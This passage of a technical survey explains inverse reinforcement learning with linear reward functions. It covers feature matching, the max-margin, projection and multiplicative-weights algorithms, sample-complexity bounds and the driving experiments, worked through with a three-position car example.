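# Linear reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning: what they can express and what they guarantee about the learner

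## Rewards as weighted sums of features, and what a guarantee compares (2000)

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, with higher numbers for better situations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. According to Choi and Kim's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (2011), Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng published the algorithms that much of the later theory builds on.

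The practical motive is that people can often do a task without being able to score it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and a mild preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng say that they drive competently and can list these considerations, but could not confidently write down the weights. Most of the theory therefore assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known considerations and that only the weights are missing.

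### A car with three positions

The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. In a simple driving example, the states are the car's three possible positions: the fast lane, the slow lane and the verge. The driver has one action for each position, which puts the car in that position at the next step. The car starts in the slow lane.

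A policy π specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each one. The return of a drive is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. V(π) is the expected return of following π from the start. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1/(1 − γ) = 10, or 9 if the rewards begin at the second step.

We can describe each position by two features, which are numbers computed from the state: the car's speed as a fraction of the limit, and whether the car is off the road. A linear reward has the form R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of features and w is the list of weights. A hurried driver might have the weights w = (0.2, −0.8), which reward speed and penalize being off the road, while a calm driver likes the slow lane best.

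| Position | Speed | Off the road | Hurried driver's reward | Calm driver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast lane | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Slow lane | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Verge | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The gain from linearity shows as soon as one writes out the value of a policy. Abbeel and Ng's derivation takes two lines:

V(π) = E[Σ γ^t R(s_t) | π] = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t) | π]

= w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t) | π] = w·μ(π).

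The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. The weights factor out of the expectation because they do not depend on where the car goes. Two policies with the same expected totals therefore have the same value under any weights, including unknown ones. Feature matching, which the next section covers, uses this fact.

A policy's occupancy measure records the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, multiply it by 1 − γ so that the entries sum to 1; without that factor they sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for the car. For any reward, the policy's value is the sum of each entry times the reward for that state-action pair. Feature expectations are less detailed because they compress the occupancy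 measure to one number per feature. Here are three policies for the car, with visits summed over actions and returns computed for the hurried driver.

| Policy | Discounted visits (fast, slow, verge) | Feature expectations | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the fast lane and stay | 9, 1, 0 | (9.5, 0) | 1.9 |
| Stay in the slow lane | 0, 10, 0 | (5, 0) | 1.0 |
| Keep to the slow lane but drift onto the verge on about 6% of moves, then steer back | 0, 9.5, 0.5 | (4.75, 0.5) | 0.55 |

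### What a weighted sum can express

"Linear" here means linear in the weights. The features can be nonlinear, such as squared speed, the distance to the nearest car, or the output of a neural network, as long as they are fixed beforehand. The rewards that some choice of weights can produce form the span of the features, and the larger this span, the less restrictive the assumption. If every state-action pair has its own indicator feature, equal to 1 at that pair and 0 elsewhere (nine features for the car), every reward that is a function of state and action is linear. Each weight is the reward for its pair, and the feature expectations are the occupancy measure.

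A small set of features can express only a small part of the possible rewards. In one of their experiments, Abbeel and Ng divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 square regions and gave each region one indicator feature. A reward that depends on the state could have a different value in each of the 16,384 cells, but these features allow only 64 free values. All cells in a region get the same reward, whatever the weights. This did no harm in the experiment because Abbeel and Ng built the true reward from the same regions. Outside such experiments, the features are a guess about what the expert cares about, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists sensitivity to that guess among the main difficulties of the field. Researchers still dispute whether linearity is a real restriction, a question that belongs with the discussion of nonlinear methods.

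The car example has three states and two features, speed and being off the road. Every linear reward gives the fast lane exactly twice what it gives the slow lane, because the car's speed there is double. The hurried driver's reward fits this rule, but the calm driver's does not, so no weights can reproduce it.

Representation error measures how far outside the span a reward lies:

ε_R = min over w of max over s of |R*(s) − w·φ(s)|,

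where R* is the true reward. One looks for the weights whose worst mistake over all states is smallest and reports that worst mistake. For the calm driver the second weight can match the verge exactly, at −0.8. The first weight w₁ then has to serve both lanes, with errors |0.1 − w₁| in the fast lane and |0.2 − w₁/2| in the slow lane. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at w₁ = 0.2, and there ε_R = 0.1.

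An error of 0.1, though small next to the verge penalty of 0.8, is enough to put the lanes in the wrong order. The best approximation to the calm driver's reward has weights (0.2, −0.8), the same as the hurried driver's. A learner that optimised it would move to the fast lane and earn 0.2 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.1 under the calm driver's reward, whereas staying in the slow lane would earn 2.0. A small representation error can thus change which policy is best, and because the error recurs at every step, the loss builds up over the drive. Later theorems bound that loss in terms of ε_R. Adding an indicator feature for the slow lane would remove the error here, since the span would then contain every reward on the three positions, but somebody has to know to add it.

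### Ng and Russell's formulation

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began without features. They took the expert's whole policy as known, assumed it optimal, and characterised every reward function that would make it so. Number the actions in each state so that the expert always takes action a₁, and let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a. For a reward that depends on the state, the policy is optimal exactly when

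(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a,

with the inequality holding in every state.

Under the expert's policy, the vector of state values satisfies V = R + γP_{a₁}V, so V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R. The factor in front of this expression in the formula compares the expected value of the next state when the agent follows the policy with that when it deviates for a single step. If no single-step deviation improves on the policy in any state, no multi-step deviation does either, so one inequality per state and action is enough to show that the policy is optimal.

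If an expert always chooses the slow lane, the value of starting in any position s is R(s) + 9R(slow). The second term is the same for every position, so the inequality reduces to R(slow) ≥ R(fast) and R(slow) ≥ R(verge). The calm driver's reward satisfies both conditions. So does a reward that gives the slow lane 1 and everything else 0, and so do infinitely many others.

The all-zero reward satisfies the condition for any policy and environment, because both sides are then zero. Every policy is optimal under it, including the expert's. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. Any constant reward also satisfies the condition, since each row of P_{a₁} and of P_a sums to 1 and the constant cancels in the difference. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) describes a class of problems in which only the zero reward makes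 the expert optimal, but no such problems exist when rewards are assigned to states, because nonzero constant rewards also make the expert optimal. The paper's stricter condition is more informative. It requires a reward under which every deviation from the expert's policy does strictly worse, and such a reward may not exist, for instance when two actions have identical effects.

To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell added preferences of their own. In Komanduru and Honorio's statement of the resulting program, one maximises

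Σ over states of (min over a ≠ a₁ of the expert's advantage over a) − λ‖R‖₁,

where the advantage is the left-hand side of the inequality, subject to the inequality itself and to a cap R_max on the size of any reward. The sum favours rewards that make the expert's action beat the next-best action clearly. The penalty, the total size of all rewards multiplied by λ, favours rewards that are zero in most states. The cap keeps the margins from growing without limit. All of it is a linear program, for which fast solvers exist.

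How much of the answer comes from the data? For the slow-lane expert, with R_max = 1, one can solve the program by hand:

- If λ is below 1.5, the program returns 1 for the slow lane and −1 for the other two positions.
- Between 1.5 and 3, it returns 1 for the slow lane and 0 elsewhere.
- Above 3, it returns zero everywhere.

The inferred attitude to the verge moves from strong dislike to indifference as the analyst changes one parameter, even though the demonstrations stay the same. The 2000 paper presented these criteria as heuristics, and others have changed them. Choi and Kim, for example, replaced the margin over the next-best action with the sum of margins over all other actions, because the original choice may fail when several policies are optimal.

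The tabular program has one unknown per state and one constraint for each state and each alternative action, which is impractical for a large state space and impossible for a continuous one. Ng and Russell therefore wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known basis functions φ₁ to φ_d with unknown coefficients. Since value is linear in reward, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of the values it would have if each basis function were the whole reward. The program stays linear and has only d unknown weights. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, describes the remaining adjustments, which are to impose the constraints only at a sample of states, bound the weights, and replace the optimality requirement with a soft penalty. The penalty is needed because no reward in the span of the basis functions may make the expert optimal.

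The linear form also works when the observer has only recorded trajectories. The algorithm averages the discounted features along them and picks weights under which the expert's estimated value exceeds that of the policies found so far. It then computes an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. When the expert's estimated value falls below that of a listed policy, the difference counts double, a factor that Choi and Kim describe as heuristically chosen. So Ng and Russell introduced the linear form to make the computation feasible, and none of their theorems depended on it.

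### A good reward, a good policy, and two different gaps

Someone who runs such an algorithm may want the reward itself, to understand the expert or to reuse it elsewhere, or may only want a policy that does the task well. The learner can match the expert's behaviour while getting the reward wrong. Suppose the hurried driver stays in the slow lane out of habit, and the learner uses the two features of the table and assumes an optimal expert. The inequality R(slow) ≥ R(fast) becomes w₁/2 ≥ w₁, so w₁ cannot be positive. The learner must conclude that speed is worthless or bad, although the driver likes it. One admissible answer, w = (−0.6, −0.4), makes the slow lane strictly best, so the learner copies the driver perfectly. But if roadworks close the slow lane, the same weights make the verge better than the fast lane, and the learner drives onto the verge and stays there.

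Recovered rewards are also hard to score. Arora and Doshi point out that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so rewards that look very different can produce the same behaviour. Even a small difference between two rewards can lead to very different behaviour. Counting the states in which the learner's action differs from the expert's is also an unreliable measure, since a single wrong action may ruin the task. They choose instead to measure the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned one, with both values computed from the true reward. An experimenter can calculate this difference only when the true reward is known, but a theorem can bound it even when the reward is unknown. Abbeel and Ng gave this kind of guarantee. Their algorithm may not recover the driver's weights, but its policy still performs nearly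 as well as the driver when judged by those weights.

Nearly as well as the driver, though, is not nearly as well as possible. The learner's gap to the optimum splits in two:

V(best policy) − V(learner) = [V(best policy) − V(expert)] + [V(expert) − V(learner)].

All the values use the true reward. The last bracket is the gap to the expert, and most theorems in this literature bound only that gap. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, likewise guarantee a policy nearly as good as the expert's, given enough examples. If the expert is optimal, the other bracket is zero, so a bound on the gap to the expert is also a bound on the gap to the optimum. Abbeel and Ng did not require an optimal expert; their expert is trying to maximise the reward "without necessarily succeeding".

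In the table above, the expert is the hurried driver, who stays in the slow lane and earns 1.0. The best policy moves to the fast lane and earns 1.9. The learner imitates the driver imperfectly, sometimes drifting onto the verge, and earns 0.55. Its gap to the expert is 0.45 and its gap to the optimum is 1.35. More demonstrations and a better algorithm can shrink the gap to the expert, but as long as the learner aims to match the driver, they don't address the 0.9 gap between the driver and the optimum. The gap to the expert can also be negative, since a learner that chose the fast lane would earn 0.9 more than the driver.

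We can't tell from demonstrations on this road how far the expert falls short of the optimum under their own reward. The calm driver and the hurried driver both stay in the slow lane, so their recordings are identical, but staying there is optimal only under the calm driver's reward. A bound on the gap to the optimum therefore requires an assumption about how good the expert is. Kim and colleagues make this assumption explicit by declaring an upper limit on each demonstrator's shortfall and keeping every reward under which the demonstrator stays within it. For the hurried driver, a limit of 0.9 admits speed weights up to 0.2, including the true one, while a limit of zero excludes the true weight. Their recovery results therefore assume that the declared limits don't exclude any of the rewards they aim to recover.

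The split also determines what happens when a learner uses an inferred reward in a new environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers experts who favour better actions but don't always take the best one, and whose behaviour fits a reward close to the true one. The learned reward then transfers with the usual estimation error plus a term for the expert's own suboptimality. If the learner is wrong only about how randomly the expert acts, that term grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch adds little error.

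## Matching the expert's feature totals (2004)

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee limits the gap to the expert, and it rests on a single inequality. Suppose a learner has found a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, written μ_E. Then for any weights w whose absolute values add up to at most 1,

|V(π̃) − V(expert)| = |w·(μ(π̃) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε.

The symbol ‖·‖₂ stands for Euclidean length. A weighted sum of differences can't exceed the length of the weight vector times the length of the difference vector (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and a vector whose absolute entries sum to at most 1 has length at most 1. The weights need a cap because doubling them doubles every gap. If the features are between 0 and 1, capping the sum of the absolute weights at 1 also keeps each reward between −1 and 1.

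The inequality holds for all such weights, so the learner can do nearly as well as the expert without finding the true weights. In the car example, the feature expectations of staying in the slow lane and of occasionally drifting onto the verge are 0.56 apart. The hurried driver's returns from the two differ by 0.45, and the difference cannot exceed 0.56 for any driver whose weights are within the cap.

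In *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) explain why it makes sense to minimise the distance between the learner's feature expectations and the expert's. They treat the problem as a game in which an opponent picks a weight vector of length at most 1 to maximise how far the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's. The opponent's best choice points from the learner's feature expectations to the expert's, and the resulting loss equals the distance between them, so reducing that distance reduces the learner's worst-case loss.

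### The max-margin algorithm

The learner still has to find such a policy, and it can't check them all. The car has 27 policies that fix one action per position, and a grid of 16,384 cells with four actions has 4 to the power of 16,384. Abbeel and Ng instead assume a planner, meaning a reinforcement learning algorithm that returns an optimal policy for any reward function it receives. The learner also needs the transition probabilities or a simulator, the features, and an estimate of μ_E. The algorithm then runs as follows:

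1. Pick any policy π₀ and compute its feature expectations μ₀.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin t. In symbols, maximise t subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ_j + t for every policy j on the list.
3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for the reward w·φ, add it and its feature expectations to the list, and go back to step 2.

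Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning step, in which the algorithm guesses a reward that would explain why the expert behaves differently from the listed policies. It resembles Ng and Russell's program for recorded trajectories, but the limit on Euclidean length makes the program quadratic instead of linear. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap, solves the same problem. Here one group is the expert's single point and the other is the learner's list. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano describes the weights as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner. The planner then looks for a policy that the classifier would label as the expert's.

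When the algorithm stops, for any weights of length at most 1, including the true ones, at least one listed policy earns no less than the expert's return minus ε. Which policy does so depends on the weights, and the true weights are unknown, so Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer test the policies by hand and pick an acceptable one. By Carathéodory's theorem on convex combinations, the designer needs to examine at most k + 1 of them, however many iterations the algorithm took.

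### Mixed policies

Instead of testing the policies by hand, one can combine them. A mixed policy draws one policy from the list at the start of each run, with fixed probabilities, and follows it to the end. Its feature expectations are the average of the listed policies' feature expectations, weighted by those probabilities. By varying the probabilities, the learner can reach every point in the convex hull of the listed feature expectations, the smallest convex region that contains them all. A second quadratic program finds the point in the hull closest to μ_E. The largest margin in step 2 equals the distance from μ_E to the hull, so once the margin is below ε, the best mix has feature expectations within ε of μ_E and the opening inequality applies.

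A mix can match the expert's totals while behaving quite differently. If the expert is the drifting driver, with totals of (4.75, 0.5), one exact match stays in the slow lane on 17 drives out of 18 and, on the other, moves onto the verge at the first step and stays there. Under the hurried driver's weights, this mix earns 0.55 on average, the same as the expert, but the guarantee doesn't cover single drives, which earn either 1.0 or −7.1.

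Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed how to turn any mixed policy into a single policy that has the same value and chooses its action at random in each state. The method averages the occupancy measures of the component policies, weighted by the mixing probabilities. In each state, the new policy takes each action in proportion to its averaged visits. Applied to the mix above, this gives a driver who leaves the slow lane with a probability of about 0.6% at each step and then stays on the verge permanently. The average return is still 0.55. The mix, this new driver and the original expert, who steers back after every drift, all have the same feature totals, so the two features don't distinguish them.

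### The projection version and its geometry

Abbeel and Ng's second algorithm chooses the weights without quadratic programming. It tracks one point, μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mix of policies. In each round it sets the weights to μ_E − μ̄, uses the planner to find the optimal policy under those weights, and draws a line from μ̄ to the new policy's feature expectations. The point on that line closest to μ_E becomes the new μ̄.

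For the car, suppose the expert always keeps to the slow lane, at (5, 0), and the learner starts with a policy that goes straight to the verge. Two rounds are enough:

| Round | Current mix | μ̄ | Distance to expert | New weights (speed, off the road) | Planner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Verge | (0.5, 9) | 10.06 | (4.5, −9) | Fast lane |
| 1 | ¼ verge, ¾ fast lane | (7.25, 2.25) | 3.18 | (−2.25, −2.25) | Slow lane |
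| 2 | Slow lane | (5, 0) | 0 | none | none |

The first weights favour speed because a car on the verge has a lower speed total than the expert, and the next ones penalise speed because the mix's total is now too high. Each set of weights corrects the current mix and need not describe the expert's preferences. The last set penalises speed even if the expert is the hurried driver, who likes it.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) showed that the projection version is the Frank–Wolfe method, an optimisation method from 1956. The feature expectations of all possible policies, including mixed ones, form a polytope, a flat-sided region. For the car it is a triangle with corners at (9.5, 0), (5, 0) and (0.5, 9), the totals of the fast lane, the slow lane and the verge. The learner has to find the point of this region nearest to μ_E. The Frank–Wolfe method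 does this without listing all the corners, which would be infeasible in a large problem. In each round it finds the corner farthest in a given direction and moves part of the way towards it. Finding that corner is the same as finding the optimal policy for a linear reward, which planners already do. Zahavy and colleagues also update the mixing probabilities in every round, which makes the final quadratic program unnecessary.

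### Why the algorithm stops

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem says that both versions reach a margin of at most ε after at most

n = O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1−γ)ε) ) )

iterations, for k features between 0 and 1.

The proof uses plane geometry. Let d be the distance from the current mix to the expert, and let D = √k/(1−γ), the largest possible distance between the feature expectations of two policies. The planner maximises reward in the direction from the mix to the expert. It could have chosen the expert's policy, so the new policy lies at least as far in that direction as the expert does. In the worst case it lies exactly as far, but a distance D off to the side. The mix, the expert and the new policy then form a right-angled triangle with legs d and D. The distance from the expert to the nearest point on the longest side is the triangle's height, dD/√(d² + D²).

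So each round multiplies the distance by at most D/√(D² + d²). While d is above ε, this factor is at most about 1 − ε²/(2D²), so shrinking the distance from D to ε takes roughly (2D²/ε²)·ln(D/ε) rounds. Substituting √k/(1−γ) for D gives the theorem. The max-margin version does at least as well because it uses the best point in the whole hull, not just on one line.

The corresponding lemma in the 2004 paper has k where this argument has √k. This bound is valid but looser, and it would make the iteration count grow with k². Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, reprove the lemma with √k, which agrees with the theorem. Zahavy and colleagues eliminate the logarithm by applying the known analysis of Frank–Wolfe. They also add "away steps", which remove weight from policies that entered the mix early and no longer help. The number of iterations then grows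 only with log(1/ε), at a rate that depends on the shape of the polytope. The modified version converged faster in their tests on a 5 × 5 grid and a driving simulator.

The original theorem's bound on the number of iterations is far higher than what is needed in practice. Abbeel and Ng's plot for a problem with 64 features covers 30 iterations and distances below 0.04, after multiplication by 1 − γ. For a distance of 0.04, the leading factor in the theorem is already 64/0.04² = 40,000. The projection version converged slightly faster than the other version. Planning takes the most computation in each iteration, and Shani and colleagues call the need to solve a complete decision problem every time the main practical limitation of such algorithms.

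The proof also depends on the quality of the planner. Ambainis and Lim allow it to miss the optimum by up to ε_RL, which changes ε² to ε² − ε_RL in their iteration bound. To reach ε = 0.1, the planner must therefore come within 0.01 of the optimum. The bound uses ε² because, under the reward μ_E − μ̄, the expert outscores the current mix by exactly d², the squared distance between their feature totals. A planner with a larger error may return a policy no better than the mix.

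Christiano's post describes a worse failure, in which the learner can't do something that the expert does. In its example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, but the learner never manages to. The weights may then reward collecting stars, because that distinguishes the human from the learner. A learner trained on that reward tries to collect stars and may end with very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score. The learner can't reach the expert's feature totals, so the stopping condition may never hold, and the theorem no longer applies.

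### How many demonstrations the theorem requires

So far μ_E has been exact. In practice the learner averages the discounted features over m recorded trajectories. Abbeel and Ng's second theorem states that

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories suffice for the learner's return to be at least the expert's minus ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, under every linear reward that respects the cap.

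Half of ε allows for errors in the estimate and the other half for stopping the algorithm early. Each feature's total, multiplied by 1 − γ, lies between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded quantities, therefore limits the probability that the average of m scaled totals is off by more than τ to at most 2exp(−2τ²m). The probability that this happens for at least one of the k features is at most k times that. If no feature's unscaled average is off by more than ε/(2√k), the error in the whole vector has length at most ε/2. Setting τ = (1−γ)ε/(2√k) and requiring a failure probability of at most δ gives the formula.

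The estimated totals are averages over a finite sample, so there may be no policy that reaches them exactly. In that case, the algorithm approaches the nearest totals that some mix of policies can reach. The expert's true totals are reachable and within ε/2 of the estimate, so the nearest reachable totals are also within ε/2 of the estimate.

The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, and neither does the complexity of the expert's policy, so a task with millions of states needs no more demonstrations than a small one with the same features and discount factor. The actual numbers are large all the same. Take k = 64 and γ = 0.99, for which the largest possible return is 100, and ask for a gap of at most ε = 10 with 95% confidence. Then

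m ≥ (2 × 64)/(10 × 0.01)² × ln(128/0.05) = 12,800 × 7.85 ≈ 100,000.

A gap of 1 would take 10 million trajectories. Each trajectory also has to be long, because cutting it off after 458 steps loses up to about 1 unit of return (0.99⁴⁵⁸ × 100 ≈ 1).

Part of this figure arises because the proof is looser than necessary. It bounds the Euclidean length of the error, to which all 64 features contribute, and this introduces the factor k. Under the cap on the weights, however, an error in the totals changes a return by no more than the largest error in any single feature. Syed and Schapire proved a sample bound without the factor k for their own algorithm and believe, citing a personal communication from Abbeel, that the same analysis covers the projection version. Removing the factor k = 64 from the figure above leaves about 1,600 trajectories.

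### The gridworld experiment

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm with those values of k and γ on the grid of 128 by 128 cells, which had one indicator feature for each of 64 square regions. The agent tried to move in one of four directions, but 30% of the time the action failed and the agent moved at random. Each region had a one in ten chance of a positive reward, so a typical grid had about six rewarded regions. The expert followed the optimal policy.

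They compared their algorithm with three simpler ways of imitating the expert:

- Mimicry repeats the expert's action in any cell where a recording shows the expert, and acts at random in all other cells.
- The stochastic region policy chooses actions in each region with the frequencies that the expert showed there.
- The majority region policy always takes the expert's most frequent action in the region.

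Abbeel and Ng's algorithm came close to the expert's return after a few trajectories, far fewer than the other methods needed. It needed even fewer when they specified which regions had non-zero rewards.

The two region policies never reached the expert's performance, however many recordings they received. Each applied one rule to all 256 cells of a region, but good behaviour varies from cell to cell. To stay inside a rewarding region, an agent should move right near the left edge and left near the right edge, which no single rule for the region allows. Both region policies started ahead of mimicry because a rule for a whole region needs few recordings. The inverse reinforcement learning algorithm also treated each region as a unit, but only in the reward, which had one number per region. The planner then computed a separate action for every cell, including cells the expert had never visited.

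The theorem requires 100,000 trajectories because it has to cover every reward under the cap and any distribution of feature totals, with a failure probability of 5%. The experiment needed only a few, but it reports an average over 20 random grids with sparse rewards. Abbeel and Ng also scored the best policy in the returned set by its true value, which flatters the result because a user who doesn't know the true reward can't reliably pick that policy. Their algorithm had the exact transition probabilities, which the three imitation methods did not use, and its features matched the true reward perfectly. The result is good evidence that a compact reward can reduce the number of demonstrations needed when the features are right and the dynamics are known, but it doesn't show how much of that reduction remains when those conditions fail.

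### Five ways of driving

The second experiment had no true reward. One author drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway for two minutes in each of five styles, at a fixed 25 metres per second. All other traffic was slower, so avoiding a collision sometimes meant leaving the road. The learner had 15 features, five for the car's lateral position (three lanes and the two verges) and ten for the distance to the closest car in its lane. After 30 iterations, Abbeel and Ng chose a policy by inspection.

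The table shows the percentage of time that the expert and the learner spent in collisions and in each position, written as expert / learner. It omits the left verge because neither spent more than 0.04% of the time there.

| Style | Colliding | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Right verge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0 / 0 | 13.3 / 9.0 | 20.3 / 22.9 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 6.6 / 7.6 |
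| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7 / 13.3 | 6.3 / 10.5 | 46.7 / 32.0 | 47.0 / 57.6 | 0 / 0 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.3 / 0 | 70.6 / 74.5 | 29.1 / 25.5 |
| Right lane nasty: leave the verge to hit cars | 6.0 / 5.7 | 0 / 0 | 0.3 / 0 | 29.1 / 26.7 | 70.6 / 73.3 |
| Middle lane: ignore other cars | 6.0 / 5.4 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Most entries agree to within a few percentage points. The largest discrepancy is in the nasty style, where the learner spent 32% of its time in the middle lane and the expert 47%. That learner would be a poor copy for someone who cared only about the middle lane, but slightly better than the expert for someone who cared only about collisions. Abbeel and Ng judged that the learner reproduced every style qualitatively. They could not report a return because there was no true reward. The evidence is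 purely empirical, because the second theorem, applied to 15 features and a single trajectory, allows a gap many times larger than the largest possible return.

Abbeel and Ng also reported the weights behind each chosen policy. For the nice style, the weight on collisions is −0.077, and the weights on the right, middle and left lanes are 0.0318, 0.0078 and 0.0077. The lane weights match the driver's intended order of preference, though the last two are almost equal. For the nasty style, the collision weight is 0.234. Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense but that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

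Matching totals doesn't require a reward function. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) describes a method that learns the features and adjusts the policy directly until its expected features match the expert's. The opening inequality still applies if the expert's reward lies in the span of the learned features.

### A bad expert

The inequality bounds the gap in both directions. Syed and Schapire point out that a learner who matches the expert's totals is sure to do almost as well as the expert but cannot do much better. Christiano makes the same complaint in his post, saying that the method will copy "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration. The nasty drivers in the simulator collided deliberately, but the recordings would look the same if an incompetent driver had made those collisions by mistake, and the learner would have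 copied them just as closely. More demonstrations would make the learner copy such mistakes more exactly.

This upper limit applies to the mix that matches the expert, not to every policy the algorithm finds along the way. In the car example, these policies include the fast-lane policy, which suits the hurried driver better than the driver's own habit. A designer who tested the policies by hand might well choose it, but the algorithm provides no basis for doing so.

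## Known feature signs and the cost of a reward outside the span (2007–2008)

A learner that matches a bad driver's feature totals drives as badly as that driver. Yet a designer usually knows something about the task before seeing any recordings, for instance that collisions are bad and that cars belong on the road. To use this knowledge, Syed and Schapire kept the known features, unknown weights and recorded expert, but required that increasing a feature never lower the reward. The designer therefore has to negate a feature that counts crashes.

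Each feature lies between −1 and 1, and the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The hurried driver from the car example meets these conditions if the "off the road" feature is negated. The driver's weights are then 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on minus off-road, and the three rewards are unchanged.

### A game against the worst weights

Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game. The learner picks a policy, possibly a mixed one, and an adversary picks the weights. The payoff is the learner's return minus the expert's under those weights, so the value of the game is

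v* = max over policies ψ of min over weights w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E].

The learner does not know the true weights, but they are among those the adversary can choose. A policy that beats the expert by v* under the worst weights therefore beats the expert by at least v* under the true ones.

The payoff is a weighted average of the learner's leads over the expert on each feature, so putting all the weight on the feature with the smallest lead is optimal for the adversary. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, compare this with Abbeel and Ng's class of rewards, in which the weights can point in any direction. In that class, the learner's best possible worst case is zero, which it achieves by matching the expert's totals. With nonnegative weights, the worst case can be above zero because the learner can lead on every feature at once.

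The value v* cannot be negative, since the learner could always copy the expert. Syed and Schapire need a slightly longer argument because their learner mixes only deterministic policies, while the expert may choose actions at random. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value stays the same if the adversary moves first. The learner then knows the weights, and some deterministic policy is optimal for them, so it does at least as well as the expert's policy.

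The value v* is positive exactly when some policy, mixed or not, has a higher total than the expert on every feature. The driver who sometimes drifts onto the verge has totals of (4.75, −0.5) with the new sign, and moving to the fast lane for good gives (9.5, 0). The differences are 4.75 and 0.5, and no policy does better on either feature, so v* is the smaller one, 0.5. Under the hurried driver's weights the actual improvement is larger, 1.9 − 0.55 = 1.35. If the expert never leaves the slow lane, v* is zero, because the expert spends no time off the road and no policy can improve on that. Moving to the fast lane would still be an improvement for any driver who likes speed, but v* doesn't include it.

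### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

Written out as a table, the game has one row per feature and one column per deterministic policy, which is far too many columns for a direct solution. Syed and Schapire instead adapt a method that Freund and Schapire had developed for very large games. They call the result MWAL, for multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning. It runs for a fixed number of rounds T:

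1. Give all k features the same weight.
2. Compute an optimal policy for the current weights, and its feature totals μ.
3. Convert the learner's lead on each feature i to a number between 0 and 1, g_i = ((1−γ)(μ_i − μ_E,i) + 2)/4.
4. Multiply each weight by β to the power g_i, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k/T)) is a little below 1. Rescale the weights to sum to 1 and return to step 2.
5. After T rounds, output a mixed policy that draws each of the T policies with equal probability.

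Step 4 moves weight from features on which the latest policy's total is above the expert's to features on which it is below. Suppose a designer doesn't know whether the driver likes speed, so lists speed, minus speed and minus off-road as features. The expert keeps to the slow lane, and T is 100. At first each feature has weight 1/3, so the two speed features cancel and any policy that stays on the road is optimal. Say the planner returns the fast lane. Its total is 4.5 above the expert's on speed and 4.5 below on minus speed. With β about 0.87, the new weights are 0.328, 0.339 and 0.333, which express a slight dislike of speed. The slow lane is now optimal, and the planner returns it. Its totals equal the expert's, so the weights stop changing and the planner returns the slow lane in all 99 remaining rounds. The output mix has a speed total of 5.045, against the expert's 5.

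The guarantee follows from two facts. In each round, the planner's policy beats the expert by at least v* under that round's weights, because the learner moves second and so does no worse than in the original game. And by Freund and Schapire's analysis, the learner's average lead under the changing weights exceeds its average lead under any fixed weights by at most a term of order √(ln k/T)/(1−γ). The true weights are one such fixed choice. Therefore

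V(learner) ≥ V(expert) + v* − O(√(ln k/T)/(1−γ)).

Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, proves the full version, which allows for every source of error. To have V(learner) ≥ V(expert) + v* − ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

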